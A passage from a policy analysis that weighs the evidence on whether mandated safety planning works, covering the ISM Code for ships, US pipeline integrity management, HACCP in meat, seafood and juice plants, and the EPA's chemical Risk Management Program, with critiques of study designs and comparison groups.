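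The timing also makes the Code's effect hard to isolate. Very serious and serious casualties were already lower after the Code's adoption in 1993 but before it became compulsory, perhaps because some companies prepared early or because accidents were falling for other reasons. New rules on life-saving equipment and fire testing also took effect on 1 July 1998. The models for tankers, bulk carriers and passenger ships give separate estimates for those rules and for the Code, but a regression can't separate two indicators that switch on in the same month. At least one of them must therefore have a different date in the models than in the paper's own list, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

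Knapp and Franses's models produced 260 estimates of how accidents and pollution changed when rules took effect. Of the 87 that were statistically significant, 45 showed fewer accidents or less pollution and 42 showed more. Among the estimates for safety management rules, which include the Code and some other measures, 29% showed an improvement, 14% a deterioration and 57% no clear effect. Knapp and Franses suggest that some rules appear harmful because governments pass them after disasters, when accident rates are still high.

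Preventing pollution is one of the Code's purposes, but the pollution models do not include the Code. In those models, the clearest improvements followed some of the amendments that phased out single-hull tankers. The phase-out amendments are prescriptive standards, and casualties involving pollution rose after one of them.

### Injuries and groundings in Norway

Størkersen, Antonsen and Kongsvik studied 938 ship accidents and 2,704 personal injuries on passenger ships in Norwegian waters between 2000 and 2014. Injuries fell considerably over the period, but groundings, collisions and other ship accidents rose, both in total and per 1,000 vessels.

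Their explanation is that written procedures work well for tasks such as mooring, cooking and maintenance, where most injuries happen. Safe navigation depends more on having enough crew and time to concentrate, and paperwork can distract the navigator. Shipping companies also bid for ferry contracts largely on price, which makes extra crew hard to afford.

This is plausible, and fits the concern in offshore oil that preventing everyday injuries may do little to prevent explosions. But it rests on interviews with 47 regulators, managers and crew members. The researchers did not ask them to distinguish between types of accident, and drew that link themselves. The figures also begin five years after Norway applied the Code to passenger ships, so they can't show what changed when the Code took effect. Automation, smaller crews and changes in reporting may account for part of the difference.

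### What else changed in the 1990s

The Code was introduced while port and tanker inspections were also expanding. Asian and Pacific countries began coordinated port inspections in 1994, and the United States stepped up its own that year. Mediterranean countries followed in 1998 and Indian Ocean countries in 1999. Oil and chemical companies had also started inspecting the tankers they hired. A simple before-and-after comparison would count any effect of these inspections as an effect of the Code.

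Knapp and Franses control for the number of ships detained in port where they have the data, but their indicator for port inspections marks only the start of the European scheme in 1982. Detentions are also an awkward control, because a ship may avoid detention because of better inspections in earlier years or the Code itself.

Old ships break down more often. When freight rates fall, owners scrap their oldest ships, so accidents may decline without any change in management. The worldwide study controls for the average age of the ships that had accidents, not the average age of the fleet. If the fleet becomes younger but the oldest ships still have most of the accidents, the average age of the ships that had accidents may hardly change.

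The number of accidents also depends on traffic. A ship that spends 300 days a year at sea has more chances to run aground than one that spends 200, but each counts as one ship. Shipping companies' earnings are a rough proxy for traffic, and casualties tended to rise when earnings were high. Distance travelled or port calls would be a better measure.

### Using the two start dates

Between July 1998 and July 2002, the Code applied to tankers, bulk carriers and passenger ships but not to container and general cargo ships. Researchers could use those four years for a difference-in-differences comparison, which would remove the effect of any change that affected all ships equally, such as better weather forecasts.

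If the Code works, the second group should catch up after 2002. This would be a useful further check but a less reliable one, because the first group's systems might still be improving. The same problem arises with states that adopt pollution planning laws at different dates.

None of the Greek, Korean, Norwegian or worldwide studies subtracts the change in accidents among ships still outside the Code from the change among ships that had just come under it. Knapp and Franses come closest, because they use 1998 as the Code's start date for some ship types and 2002 for others. But they estimate a separate model for each type, so they don't make this comparison.

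The IMO did not choose the first group of ships at random, and several other rules applied mainly to that group. Passenger ships had to meet new stability rules from 1997 and bulk carriers new safety rules from 1999, and double-hulled tankers were replacing single-hulled ones throughout the period. These changes would make the Code look more effective than it was. Researchers could address this by studying accidents that the other rules should hardly affect, such as collisions or crew members' falls. They would also need to check that the two groups had similar accident trends before 1998.

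Early adoption would make the Code look less effective than it was. A company with both tankers and container ships had to set up a management system in 1998 and may have used it for its whole fleet. Companies with only container ships knew their deadline was coming and may have started early. If a third of the ships with the later deadline already had proper systems by 1998, the comparison would miss about a third of the Code's effect. To check for early adoption, researchers could use certificate dates, or compare container ships whose owners also ran tankers with those whose owners did not.

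This comparison has only two groups and a handful of ship types, so a cluster of bulk carrier accidents could change the result. Because small cargo ships are exempt, a second test could compare ships just above and just below 500 gross tons. A third could compare Korea's domestic ships, which came under the Code at different dates between 2002 and 2004 depending on their cargo and size.

### The IMO's review

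The IMO's secretariat commissioned a panel of four experts to study the Code in 2023 and published their findings in September 2024. The panel noted that most earlier studies were inconclusive about the Code's specific benefits. Its own study does not settle the question, because it was designed mainly to find out how companies and governments apply the Code.

The panel interviewed 30 people from flag states, shipping companies, unions and other bodies. Most of them credited the Code with raising safety standards. The panel also used a survey of 1,501 seafarers, of whom 273 answered a question about what to improve. It read 65 accident reports, selected because they mentioned safety management, so they cannot show how common safety management failings are or how many accidents the Code prevents. The panel also analysed audits and port inspections, but had no comparison group of ships not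 covered by the Code.

The inspection figures are hard to interpret. In Asia and the Pacific, the number of port inspections that found breaches of the Code fell from 2,329 in 2013 to 1,190 in 2023, while the share of these in which inspectors detained the ship rose from 25% to 38%. Ships may be complying better, or inspectors may have stopped recording minor breaches.

The panel recommended clearer guidelines for companies and flag states, and changes to the Code itself, including a complaints procedure and more protection for captains who report breaches. The IMO is revising the guidelines first, and *IMO targets fatigue and harassment in ISM Code overhaul* reports that this work will run until 2028. According to *IMO III 12* (2026), by the classification society DNV, a sub-committee started the revision at its 12th session in July 2026 and plans to consider draft amendments at its 14th.

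## Incident rates by location and cause: pipeline integrity management

US pipeline operators must write and follow integrity management programmes, but only for stretches of pipe where a failure would do the most harm. The programmes address some causes of failure better than others. Researchers can therefore compare covered pipe with uncovered pipe, and failures that inspections can prevent with failures they can't, which are more direct comparisons than the shipping studies had. On gas transmission lines, corrosion and defective pipe caused few incidents in covered areas, but incidents from all causes were more frequent there than elsewhere. The first result is based on only five incidents, and the second partly reflects the kinds of places where covered pipe runs. There is much less evidence on lines that carry oil and other hazardous liquids.

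### How the rules work

The Research and Special Programs Administration (RSPA), which then regulated pipelines, first required integrity management for hazardous liquid pipelines. RSPA's *Pipeline Safety* (2000) took effect in March 2001 for operators with at least 500 miles of pipe, and soon afterwards for smaller operators. RSPA's *Pipeline Safety* (2003) set similar duties from February 2004 for gas transmission lines, the large, high-pressure pipes that carry gas to towns and factories. The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) now enforces both rules.

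An operator first identifies its high consequence areas. For gas, these are places where fire from a leak could reach many people. The operator can draw a circle around each point on the pipe, using larger circles for wider pipes at higher pressure, and count the homes, schools and meeting places inside it. For liquids, PHMSA's *Integrity Management* lists populated areas, navigable waterways, and sensitive drinking water sources and habitats.

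The operator then works out what could damage each covered segment. An industry standard lists nine categories of threat, including corrosion, bad welds, faulty valves, floods, operating mistakes and digging. Next, the operator ranks the segments by risk, which is the likelihood of a failure times its consequences. Suppose one segment has a 1-in-1,000 chance of rupturing in a year and a rupture would kill ten people, while another has a 1-in-200 chance and a rupture would kill one. The expected deaths are 0.01 and 0.005 a year, so the operator should inspect the first segment sooner. The gas rule also accepts cruder methods, such as relative scores and expert judgement.

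Operators can inspect a pipe by sending a device with sensors through it, filling it with water at high pressure to see whether it holds, or surveying it from above ground and digging at selected spots. The last method, direct assessment, leaves most of the pipe unexamined. Gas operators had to inspect the riskier half of their covered segments by December 2007 and the rest by December 2012. They must repair the defects they find, inspect again within seven years and keep updating the programme.

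The operator thus chooses the inspection method and any extra precautions, but it may not stop inspecting or leave a serious defect in place. For liquid lines, eCFR's *Pipeline integrity management in high consequence areas* currently requires operators to inspect every five years. If corrosion has removed more than 80% of the pipe wall's thickness, they must reduce the pressure or shut the line until they have repaired it. They have 60 or 180 days to deal with lesser defects. RSPA added repair deadlines after its advisory committee asked for them. Some members had doubted that the agency could enforce a broad duty to have a programme.

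*Gas Pipeline Safety* (2013), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, examined whether gas operators could set their own inspection intervals according to risk. It concluded that this would first require better guidance and more information.

Regulators do not approve the programmes in advance. Inspectors later review both each programme's content and how the operator carries it out, according to the National Academies' *Pipeline Safety Regulatory Framework* (2024). The programmes supplement older prescriptive standards, such as those for wall thickness, which still apply to all pipe. Any estimate of the rules' effect therefore combines the effects of planning and of compulsory inspections and repairs.

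### What the 2015 study counted

The main statistical study is *Integrity Management of Gas Transmission Pipelines in High Consequence Areas* (2015), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate pipelines. It uses incidents that operators reported between 1994 and 2013. On average, there were 47 significant incidents a year, which killed two people and injured nine. An incident counted as significant if it killed someone, put someone in hospital or cost at least $50,000 in 1984 dollars.

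Significant incidents averaged 0.13 per 1,000 miles a year in the decade before the gas rule and 0.19 in the decade after. NTSB concluded that the rate had been rising gradually before the rule and levelled off once it was in force. This might mean the rule helped, but these figures cover the whole network, and only 7% of its mileage was in high consequence areas. Operators reported 375 incidents from 2010 to 2013, 42 of them in those areas. Even if the rule had prevented half of the incidents that would otherwise have happened there, it would have lowered the national total by only 10%.

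Gas prices also affect incident counts. Until 2011, operators had to report incidents that caused at least $50,000 of damage, including the value of lost gas. Ten million cubic feet of gas is worth $30,000 at $3 per thousand cubic feet and $80,000 at $8, so a leak of that size could count as an incident in one year but not in another. In 2011, PHMSA replaced this test with a threshold based on the volume of gas lost.

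For 2010 to 2013, NTSB could compare covered and uncovered pipe directly, because PHMSA had begun to collect the mileage in high consequence areas. Covered pipe, which had the most demanding safety programme, had 0.53 incidents per 1,000 miles a year, compared with 0.30 for other pipe. For significant incidents, the rates were 0.31 and 0.19.

### Failures that inspections can and can't catch

The breakdown by cause is more favourable to the rule. The table gives NTSB's incident counts for 2010 to 2013, and yearly rates per 1,000 miles calculated from its mileage figures.

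| Cause | Incidents in high consequence areas | Rate | Incidents elsewhere | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrosion | 3 | 0.037 | 48 | 0.043 |
| Failure of pipe material or welds | 2 | 0.025 | 47 | 0.042 |
| Equipment failure | 12 | 0.150 | 92 | 0.082 |
| Excavation damage | 8 | 0.100 | 52 | 0.047 |
| Incorrect operation | 5 | 0.062 | 19 | 0.017 |
| Natural and other outside forces | 9 | 0.112 | 52 | 0.047 |
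| Other | 3 | 0.037 | 23 | 0.021 |

Inspections are mainly designed to find corrosion and defects in pipes and welds. Such problems caused 12% of incidents in high consequence areas and 28% elsewhere. The NTSB concluded that the rule had kept these failures low, but found no evidence that incidents overall had declined in the covered areas.

The difference in shares exaggerates the first result, because other causes were more common in high consequence areas. Per mile, corrosion and material failures were about 27% less frequent there than on other pipe. High consequence areas had five such incidents and would have had about seven at the rate for other pipe, so two more incidents would have erased the difference.

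Incidents from the remaining causes can also serve as a comparison group. Per mile, they were about 2.2 times as frequent in high consequence areas as elsewhere. If corrosion and material failures had followed the same pattern, there would have been about 15 of them in those areas, so the five that happened look like a reduction of two-thirds. But digging damage is more common in towns for reasons unrelated to corrosion, so this comparison probably overstates the effect. The data are consistent with anything from a small benefit to a large one.

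NTSB's other finding, that incidents overall had not declined, is also uncertain. Reported incidents in high consequence areas went from 6 in 2010 to 10, 14 and 12 in the next three years, but the reporting criteria changed in 2011. NTSB warned that trends were hard to discern over so short a period. It also lacked mileage figures from before 2010, so it could not calculate whether the incident rate in these areas had changed since the rule began.

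The rule requires operators to plan for every threat, but it sets fixed inspection and repair duties only for defects in the pipe itself. Results were best for those defects, while covered pipe did worse than other pipe on causes where operators had more freedom to choose their precautions, such as faulty equipment and digging. This suggests that any improvement came more from the compulsory inspections and repairs than from the planning, although the figures aren't enough to separate the two effects.

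### Why covered and uncovered pipe are hard to compare

The rule covers pipe because of what surrounds it, and the surroundings also affect how often incidents happen and whether they are counted. This makes it hard to isolate the rule's effect by comparing covered pipe with uncovered pipe, even though both belong to the same industry, often to the same company, and a recession or a change in gas prices affects both.

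Incident statistics make the rule look worse than it is, partly because more construction goes on in built-up areas, so diggers hit pipes more often there. An explosion in a built-up area is also more likely to injure someone or cause $50,000 of damage than the same explosion in a field, so it is more likely to be counted.

Older design rules have the opposite effect. Since 1970, federal standards have required a larger safety margin where more people live near a gas line. The basic formula for wall thickness is

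t = PD ÷ (2SF)

where P is the pressure, D the pipe's outside diameter, S the yield strength of the steel (the stress at which it starts to deform permanently) and F a factor that falls as population density rises. F is 0.72 in the most sparsely populated areas and 0.50 in typical suburbs. For a 30-inch pipe at 1,000 pounds per square inch, made of steel with a yield strength of 52,000, the wall must be 0.40 inches thick in the first case and 0.58 in the second. If corrosion thinned both walls evenly by 0.01 inches a year, the stress would reach the yield strength after about 11 years in the rural pipe and 29 in the suburban one. Corrosion failures might therefore be rarer in high consequence areas even without integrity management.

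Inspections also reach uncovered pipe, because an internal inspection device scans all the pipe between its entry and exit points, as it did on the 56.8-mile Florida section that later ruptured near Palm City. If inspection halves corrosion failures and a third of uncovered pipe is also inspected, failures on uncovered pipe fall by a sixth. Comparing covered with uncovered pipe would then show a reduction of 40% instead of 50%.

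NTSB's figures suggest that this spillover was common. Of the 163 significant incidents with the relevant information, 35 were on pipe that operators had inspected from the inside. Only about 25 significant incidents of any kind were in high consequence areas, so at least about ten of the 35 must have happened elsewhere.

The boundary is also unreliable. Operators sometimes overlook a school or a group of houses, and any incident there then counts as one on uncovered pipe. GAO's *Gas Pipeline Safety* (April 2024) reports that the formula for the danger circle assumes people near a rupture can reach shelter within 30 seconds, which may be unrealistic for people with limited mobility. PHMSA asks operators whether damage extended beyond the circle but not how far, so it has little data to correct the formula.

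A better test would follow each segment before and after its first inspection. Gas operators had about eight years to finish the first round of inspections, so researchers could compare corrosion failures on segments inspected early with those on segments not yet inspected. Because operators had to start with the riskiest pipe, researchers would need to control for the pipe's age and condition. They would also need inspection dates and failure records for each segment.

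### Differences in how operators inspected

All gas operators had the same duty to inspect, but they used different methods. Operators of intrastate pipelines, which state officials usually oversee, relied more on direct assessment than operators of interstate pipelines. Intrastate pipelines also had 27 incidents in high consequence areas, a rate per mile 27% higher than that of interstate pipelines. At the interstate rate they would have had about 21, so the difference could be due to chance. The two groups may also differ in other ways, such as the age of their pipes.

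Operators had to report earlier inspections for five incidents in high consequence areas. All five were on intrastate lines, and the operators had not inspected any of them with an internal device. In three cases, including the San Bruno rupture, they had relied on direct assessment, which checks only for corrosion, and the pipe failed for another reason. These five failures can't show how often direct assessment misses a problem.

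PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety* (2026) quotes NTSB figures showing that operators made 663 repairs per 1,000 miles inspected with internal devices, 264 with direct assessment and 35 with pressure tests. Internal devices probably find more defects, but some of the difference may be due to the condition of the pipe that operators inspected with each method. NTSB recommended that PHMSA stop allowing operators to use direct assessment alone.

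### Does federal enforcement help?

Stafford (2013), in *Will Additional Federal Enforcement Improve the Performance of Pipelines in the U.S.?*, studied the 344 operators with at least 100 miles of pipe. She tested whether operators that faced more federal inspections, enforcement cases or proposed fines in 2006–2008 did better in 2009–2010. Her regressions control for each operator's earlier record, mileage, operating regions, pipeline type and level of state enforcement.

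Stafford found no sign that federal inspections or fines improved performance. Operators that had faced larger proposed fines went on to have more incidents, probably because the regulator targeted less safe operators. If the fines themselves were the cause, each extra $1 million in proposed fines would have led to $78 million more property damage, which is implausible. She measured enforcement in an earlier period to reduce the bias from this targeting, but an operator with badly corroded pipe may attract fines in one period and have accidents in the next. She could not find variation in enforcement that was unrelated to operators' safety.

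The results for enforcement cases, in which the regulator formally pursues a violation, were more promising. Operators that faced more cases went on to have fewer injuries, less property damage and smaller spills, though not fewer incidents. This resembles the California result, where injuries fell after citations for specific failings. But a few disasters may explain the pipeline result. In 2010 only seven of the 344 operators reported any injuries, and one of them accounted for 51 of the 64 injuries. Each additional case was associated with about 390 fewer barrels spilled over two years, an implausibly large reduction for a typical operator, given that the average operator spilled only 650 barrels in that time.

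The study also covers enforcement of all federal pipeline rules, so it does not show whether enforcing integrity management in particular makes pipelines safer.

### Hazardous liquid lines

Stafford's results on spills are among the few published outcomes for liquid lines, but she didn't compare pipe covered by the rule with uncovered pipe. The NTSB study can't substitute for that comparison because it covers only gas lines, which fall under a different rule. Unlike the gas rule, the liquid rule protects rivers and drinking water as well as people, and it requires more frequent inspections and the use of internal inspection devices unless that is impracticable.

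Liquid lines should be easier to study than gas lines in some respects. According to PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety Repair Criteria for Hazardous Liquid and Gas Transmission Pipelines* (2026), the integrity management repair requirements apply to about 41% of liquid mileage, compared with less than 18% for gas. Operators must also report liquid spills as small as five gallons, so there are more events to count. The integrity management rule for liquid lines took effect about three years before the one for gas lines. Researchers could compare corrosion failures on the two kinds of line during those years, but few operators would have finished their first inspections by then, and oil and gas corrode pipes differently.

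In 2019 PHMSA extended some inspection duties to liquid lines outside high consequence areas. GAO's *Pipeline Safety* (2021) found that PHMSA had no measures to tell whether these changes were improving safety. PHMSA officials replied that data were not yet available because some deadlines were years away. GAO pointed out that other deadlines were sooner and that PHMSA already collected data it could use.

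GAO treated its recommendation as implemented in 2024, although the measures PHMSA had adopted by then mostly tracked compliance. PHMSA aimed for every operator to follow the new rules and began tracking accidents on the lines newly required to report. Its outcome target, cutting deaths from 25 to 21 a year, covered hazardous materials moved by road and rail as well as by pipeline. PHMSA put off evaluating the rule until it had five years of data.

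### Rule changes since 2019

PHMSA also extended gas inspections beyond high consequence areas in 2019. By 2022 this had added 24,000 miles, more than doubling the mileage subject to assessment. Five operators told GAO they had already been inspecting some of this pipe voluntarily, which is further evidence of spillover. The extension also makes it less useful to compare pipe inside and outside high consequence areas, because much of the pipe outside them now gets similar inspections.

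The national figures show no clear improvement so far. Significant gas transmission incidents averaged 61 a year from 2010 to 2022 in GAO's figures, compared with 59 a year from 2010 to 2013 in NTSB's. But much of the longer period came before the new duties took effect, and GAO reported that several state and industry representatives thought it was too early to judge the benefits.

Regulators have moved both towards planning and away from it. After San Bruno, the NTSB doubted that operators were properly assessing whether they needed valves that can quickly shut off a ruptured line. Since 2022, PHMSA has required such valves, or equivalent technology, on most large new and replaced lines. The National Academies note that operators can no longer use their own risk analysis to decide against installing them.

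When a town grows up around a gas line, the operator has usually had to lower the pressure, pass a pressure test or install stronger pipe. Under a rule that took effect in March 2026, the operator can use integrity management instead if the pipe meets certain conditions. PHMSA expects the rule to save $461 million a year. As evidence of safety, the agency cites 46 special permits it has granted for similar arrangements since 2004, with no reported leak or rupture on the pipe they covered.

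That record is reassuring but not strong evidence. PHMSA rejected about half of the applications, usually because the pipe was unsuitable, so the permits covered better pipe than average. Also, if the permits covered 200 miles for ten years on average, ordinary gas pipe outside high consequence areas would be expected to have only 0.6 reported incidents over the same distance and time. No incidents would then be the most likely result even if the permits had no effect on safety.

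In July 2026 PHMSA proposed replacing the repair deadlines for gas and liquid lines with a single three-tier schedule, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. *Trump's Transportation Department Reduces Energy Disruptions for Americans* (PHMSA, 2026) estimates savings of $390 million a year. If fixed repair deadlines keep corrosion and material failures low, the effect of changing those deadlines will be especially worth measuring.

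Another 2026 proposal could make that harder. It would set the property damage threshold for reporting at $149,700 for both gas and liquid lines, according to the policy tracker PolicyRisk. The threshold was $50,000 during the years that NTSB studied. Unless researchers applied the new threshold to earlier years too, part of any fall in reported incidents would come from the change in definition.

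## Food and chemical plants: hazard plans judged by samples, illness and accident reports

Pipeline operators report their own incidents, but government inspectors sample raw meat and test it for Salmonella. After the United States required meat and poultry plants to follow hazard plans, the share of samples with Salmonella fell for all seven products tested, by 20% to 77%. But the same rule also set a limit on Salmonella, and none of the main studies can separate the effect of the plans from that of the limit. The evidence on seafood and juice is more limited. Chemical plants report their own accidents, and those reports show a decline. In the most detailed study, however, the decline came mainly from fewer worker injuries, and accidents with consequences beyond the site did not decline.

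### A control point in a juice plant

The 1996 meat and poultry rule requires a method called hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP). The FDA applied the same method to seafood in 1995 and to juice in 2001. A critical control point is a step where a failure would probably introduce a hazard or let one persist. Food Safety Magazine's *Recent FDA Juice HACCP Regulations* explains that the firm must set limits, monitor each point, correct failures, keep records and verify that the plan works.

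Take a firm that presses apples and worries about E. coli from the orchard. Its control point is the pasteuriser. If two seconds of heating at 72°C kills 90% of the bacteria, the share that survives t seconds is

N ÷ N₀ = 10^(−t/2)

Ten seconds at 72°C leaves one bacterium in 100,000 alive, so the firm makes that its critical limit. A thermometer records the juice's temperature continuously. If the temperature drops to 70°C, a valve sends the juice back for reheating and a worker logs the fault. Each week someone checks the thermometer against an accurate one and reads the log.

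The firm chose heat over other treatments, but the juice rule required it to reduce the most resistant pathogens 100,000-fold, as Just Food reported when the FDA issued the rule. The rule is therefore both a planning mandate and a performance standard. NC State Extension's *Juice HACCP (21 CFR Part 120)* notes that juice from a processor without a working plan counts as adulterated under federal law.

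### What inspectors found on raw meat

The Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), which inspects meat for the Department of Agriculture, picks plants at random, takes random samples of their products and tests them in its own laboratories. Because FSIS does the testing, a plant can't improve its results by recording fewer problems, the way an employer can by recording fewer injuries. This is also an argument for having outsiders measure how AI models behave.

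The table gives results from FSIS's *Progress Report on Salmonella Testing of Raw Meat and Poultry Products, 1998-2003*. The baselines come from national surveys done before the rule, and the last column is calculated from the other figures.

| Product | Baseline | 1998 | 2000 | 2003 | Change, baseline to 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broiler chickens | 20.0% | 10.8% | 9.1% | 12.8% | −36% |
| Market hogs | 8.7% | 5.8% | 6.2% | 2.5% | −71% |
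| Cows and bulls | 2.7% | 1.1% | 2.2% | 1.5% | −44% |
| Steers and heifers | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | −60% |
| Ground beef | 7.5% | 6.4% | 3.3% | 1.7% | −77% |
| Ground chicken | 44.6% | 4.2% | 13.8% | 35.5% | −20% |
| Ground turkey | 49.9% | 36.5% | 25.7% | 25.4% | −49% |

Some of these figures are based on few samples. The 1998 result for ground chicken comes from 24 samples, whereas the 2003 result for ground beef comes from about 29,000.

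FSIS warns against reading too much into the comparison, because it designed the tests to check individual plants and samples different plants each year. The baseline surveys also gave more weight to plants that produced more, while the later figures do not. If one plant produces 90% of the chicken and has Salmonella on 25% of its birds, and another produces the rest and has it on 5%, the weighted rate is 23%. If inspectors take equal numbers of samples from each plant, the unweighted rate is 15%, although neither plant has changed. For broilers, dropping the weights probably raised the later figures instead, because large plants had lower rates than small ones in most years.

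FSIS also began screening samples with a DNA-based test in 2003, and WATTAgNet, a poultry trade publication, argues that comparisons across test methods may not be valid. WATTAgNet's *Will tougher Salmonella standards for poultry reduce human illness* reports that an FSIS committee decided in 2012 that these samples could not provide a valid estimate of national Salmonella prevalence.

The declines in ground beef and hogs still seem too large to be entirely due to sampling quirks. But the rule covered every federally inspected plant, so there is no comparison group to show how much of the decline it caused.

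The estimated drop in Salmonella illnesses from chicken depends heavily on the end year. Williams and Ebel estimated in 2012 that contamination of broilers fell by 56% between 1995 and 2000, and that broilers caused 190,000 fewer Salmonella illnesses in 2000 than in 1995, according to Food Safety News' *FSIS final rule on pathogen reduction still making a difference*. But 2000 was the best year in the FSIS data. In large plants, the share of broilers with Salmonella rose from 7.5% to 12.2% over the next three years, and most of that rise came before the new laboratory test. If illnesses move in proportion to contamination, there would have been about 120,000 fewer illnesses in 2003 than in 1995. The study was a before-and-after comparison, according to Food Safety News' *HACCP Credited for Reducing Salmonella Cases from Chicken* (2012), so other changes in the late 1990s could account for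 part of the decline.

### The plan or the limit?

The 1996 rule set a Salmonella limit for each product at roughly its old national average. FSIS judges a plant on a set of samples and allows enough positives that a plant at the limit has an 80% chance of passing. For example, if the limit is 20% and FSIS tests 51 broilers, allowing 12 positives gives about that chance. A plant with Salmonella on 30% of its birds would pass only about one time in five, so it would have a strong reason to improve, regardless of what was in its plan.

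The rule applied to large plants from January 1998, to small ones a year later and to very small ones a year after that. For plants of each size, the limit and the planning duty took effect together, so the staggered dates could help a researcher estimate the effect of the rule as a whole, but not the separate effects of the limit and the planning duty.

The trends are only weak evidence about whether the plans worked. Once a plant comfortably meets a contamination limit, the limit gives it little reason to keep improving. Chicken fits that pattern, since contamination fell well below the limit and then slowly rose again. But contamination in ground beef kept falling until it was less than a quarter of the limit. The plans may have been working, or something else may have been putting pressure on beef processors.

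A better test would look at plants that already met the limit before 1998. The planning duty was the main change for them, so planning would more plausibly explain a fall in contamination. Researchers would need test results for individual plants from before the rule. They could also study a change in the limit that left the planning duty alone.

### Seafood and juice

The seafood rule did not add a comparable limit on contamination, so it is closer to a test of planning alone. It applied to about 3,600 US processors, most of them small businesses. FDA's evaluation of 1998 and 1999 reported substantial progress in carrying out the programme, but this measures compliance rather than whether the fish became safer.

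In *Was It Something I Ate?*, a 2005 working paper that became a journal article in 2008, Alberini, Lichtenberg and colleagues used the FDA's inspection records to model how the agency chose which plants to inspect. They then examined whether the threat of inspection changed compliance and whether plants that followed a HACCP plan were cleaner. The plans did not improve compliance with the FDA's older sanitation standards, although the agency had expected them to. The threat of inspection had a statistically significant effect on sanitation but not on compliance with the HACCP rule.

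This finding is discouraging for planning, but it isn't evidence that the plans failed to prevent illness. A processor might keep tuna cold enough to stop toxins forming, as a HACCP plan would require, and still have dirty floors. Inspectors can also see a dirty floor more easily than a weak hazard analysis, so a manager who expects a visit may sensibly clean first. One strength of the outcome measure is that inspectors recorded it, but it is at least one step removed from illness.

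Minor and Parrett (2017), in *Economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP Rule*, estimated that the rule prevented 462 to 508 juice-related illnesses a year. They applied difference-in-differences to Centers for Disease Control and Prevention records for 1998 to 2008.

However, one large outbreak can distort these figures. An outbreak that sickened 1,500 people would add 500 illnesses a year to a three-year average, as much as the whole estimated effect. The rule's required 100,000-fold reduction may also account for most of the improvement. Pasteurisation kills bacteria whether or not the firm has thought carefully about its other hazards, so this result is weak evidence that planning itself works.

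### What chemical plants must plan and report

In 1990, after the Bhopal disaster of 1984 and a 1989 explosion in Pasadena, Texas, that killed 23 people, Congress told OSHA and the EPA to write rules on chemical accidents. OSHA's Process Safety Management rule, issued in 1992, is meant to protect workers, and the EPA's Risk Management Program, issued in 1996, is meant to protect the public and the environment. The EPA rule requires plants with more than a threshold amount of a listed chemical to assess their hazards, including a worst-case release, run a prevention programme, prepare for emergencies and file a summary with the agency. The EPA sorts processes into three levels by risk, and the prevention duties at the strictest level are essentially the same as OSHA's.

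The EPA's rule requires plants to report five-year accident histories, while OSHA's does not require accident reports. *Accident Epidemiology and the RMP Rule* (Kleindorfer, Lowe and colleagues, 2007) describes these histories as the best data available on chemical process accidents. Plants must report an accident if even one worker's injury needs medical treatment, whereas the corresponding European threshold was six people in hospital for at least 24 hours. The American records therefore contain many more events, but managers also have more discretion over whether to count minor injuries.

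### Ten thousand plants that filed twice

Plants first filed in 1999–2000 and again in 2004–05. Kleindorfer and colleagues followed the 10,446 plants that filed both times and remained registered. The first accident histories mostly cover the years before the plans were due, and the second mostly cover the years after, so the study compares the same plants before and after the deadline.

Reported accidents fell significantly, with nearly all of the decline in accidents that injured employees or contractors. Accidents with consequences outside the plant did not become less frequent, and accidents overall did not become less severe. But the plants were holding more hazardous chemicals and industry output was growing during this time, so off-site safety may still have improved somewhat.

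The team thought the rule might have protected workers, for example by prompting plants to move staff away from dangerous equipment. But they also thought it reasonable to attribute at least some of the decline to changes in what plants reported, since injury records kept for OSHA had shifted in the same way. The pattern fits that explanation, since managers have much less discretion over whether to report that a neighbourhood was evacuated. Off-site accidents are rarer, though, so a modest fall in them would be harder to detect.

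Another problem is that many of these plants had been subject to nearly identical OSHA requirements since 1992, so for them the EPA rule added mainly paperwork and public disclosure. The comparison therefore cannot show what those plants gained when they first had to plan.

The rule may have had its largest effect at plants that stopped filing. The number of filers dropped from 15,145 to 12,065, and the team concluded that many plants had cut their stocks below the threshold or switched to safer materials. Some water treatment works gave up chlorine gas. Other plants may have cut their stocks to just below the threshold, as some did in Massachusetts, or failed to file. But a plant that no longer stores chlorine gas can't release it, and a comparison of plants that filed twice leaves out that benefit.

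The team concluded that official forecasts of the rule's benefits had been very optimistic.

### The fall in accidents since 2014

EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), which proposes repealing much of a 2024 tightening of the rule, reports 147 accidents at 12,396 registered plants in 2014 and 81 at 11,510 in 2023. Accidents fell 45%, and accidents per plant fell 41%. A drop of that size is unlikely to be due to chance.

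The agency infers from the decline that plants already had successful prevention programmes. *EPN Comments on Risk Management Programs* (2026), written by former EPA staff at the Environmental Protection Network, disputes this. No change in planning duties coincided with the decline, because the basic rule was in force throughout the decade and the main duties added in 2024 do not apply until May 2027. The proposal also has no comparison group, so better equipment, a different mix of plants or a drop in reporting could have produced the same figures. The agency evidently considers under-reporting a current problem, since the proposal raises the possibility of stricter duties for plants caught not reporting accidents.

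A second set of reports shows the opposite trend. Companies must notify the Chemical Safety Board, an independent federal investigator, of serious releases. Those reports rose from 83 in 2021 to 131 in 2025, and releases that injured or killed someone rose from 60 to 89, according to a campaign group's analysis described in Inside Climate News' *Chemical Accidents Rise, Analysis Shows, as Trump Administration Proposes Weakening Safety Rules*. The two sets of reports overlap for only three years and use different definitions. The Board's reports also begin only in April 2020, so part of the rise may come from companies learning that they had to report. Neither trend is strong evidence about whether hazard planning works.

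### Reading the same data three ways

The 2024 amendments required refineries and chemical manufacturers to analyse safer technologies, and required 662 higher-risk plants to adopt at least one safety measure. In support of repeal, EPA notes that about 72% of those 662 plants had no reportable accident from 2019 to 2023. But five years without an accident is little evidence that a plant manages its hazards well. The 662 plants had 184 accidents in total, an average of 0.28 each. If they were all equally dangerous and accidents happened at random, about 76% would have had none (e^−0.28).

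The same figures could support the amendments. In 2023 these plants made up 6% of the total but had 35 of the 81 accidents, about 12 times the rate at other plants. Part of that gap reflects how the plants were selected, since having had an accident was one way to get on the list.

New Jersey already had a similar requirement to study safer technologies. In 2019 the EPA found that accident rates there and in other places with such rules were no lower than the national rate, and concluded that a national rule would probably not work. In 2022 it decided that New Jersey had too few accidents in the relevant industries, between zero and two a year, to support any conclusion. In 2026 it again called the data limited, but treated the lack of demonstrated benefit as a reason to repeal the national rule.

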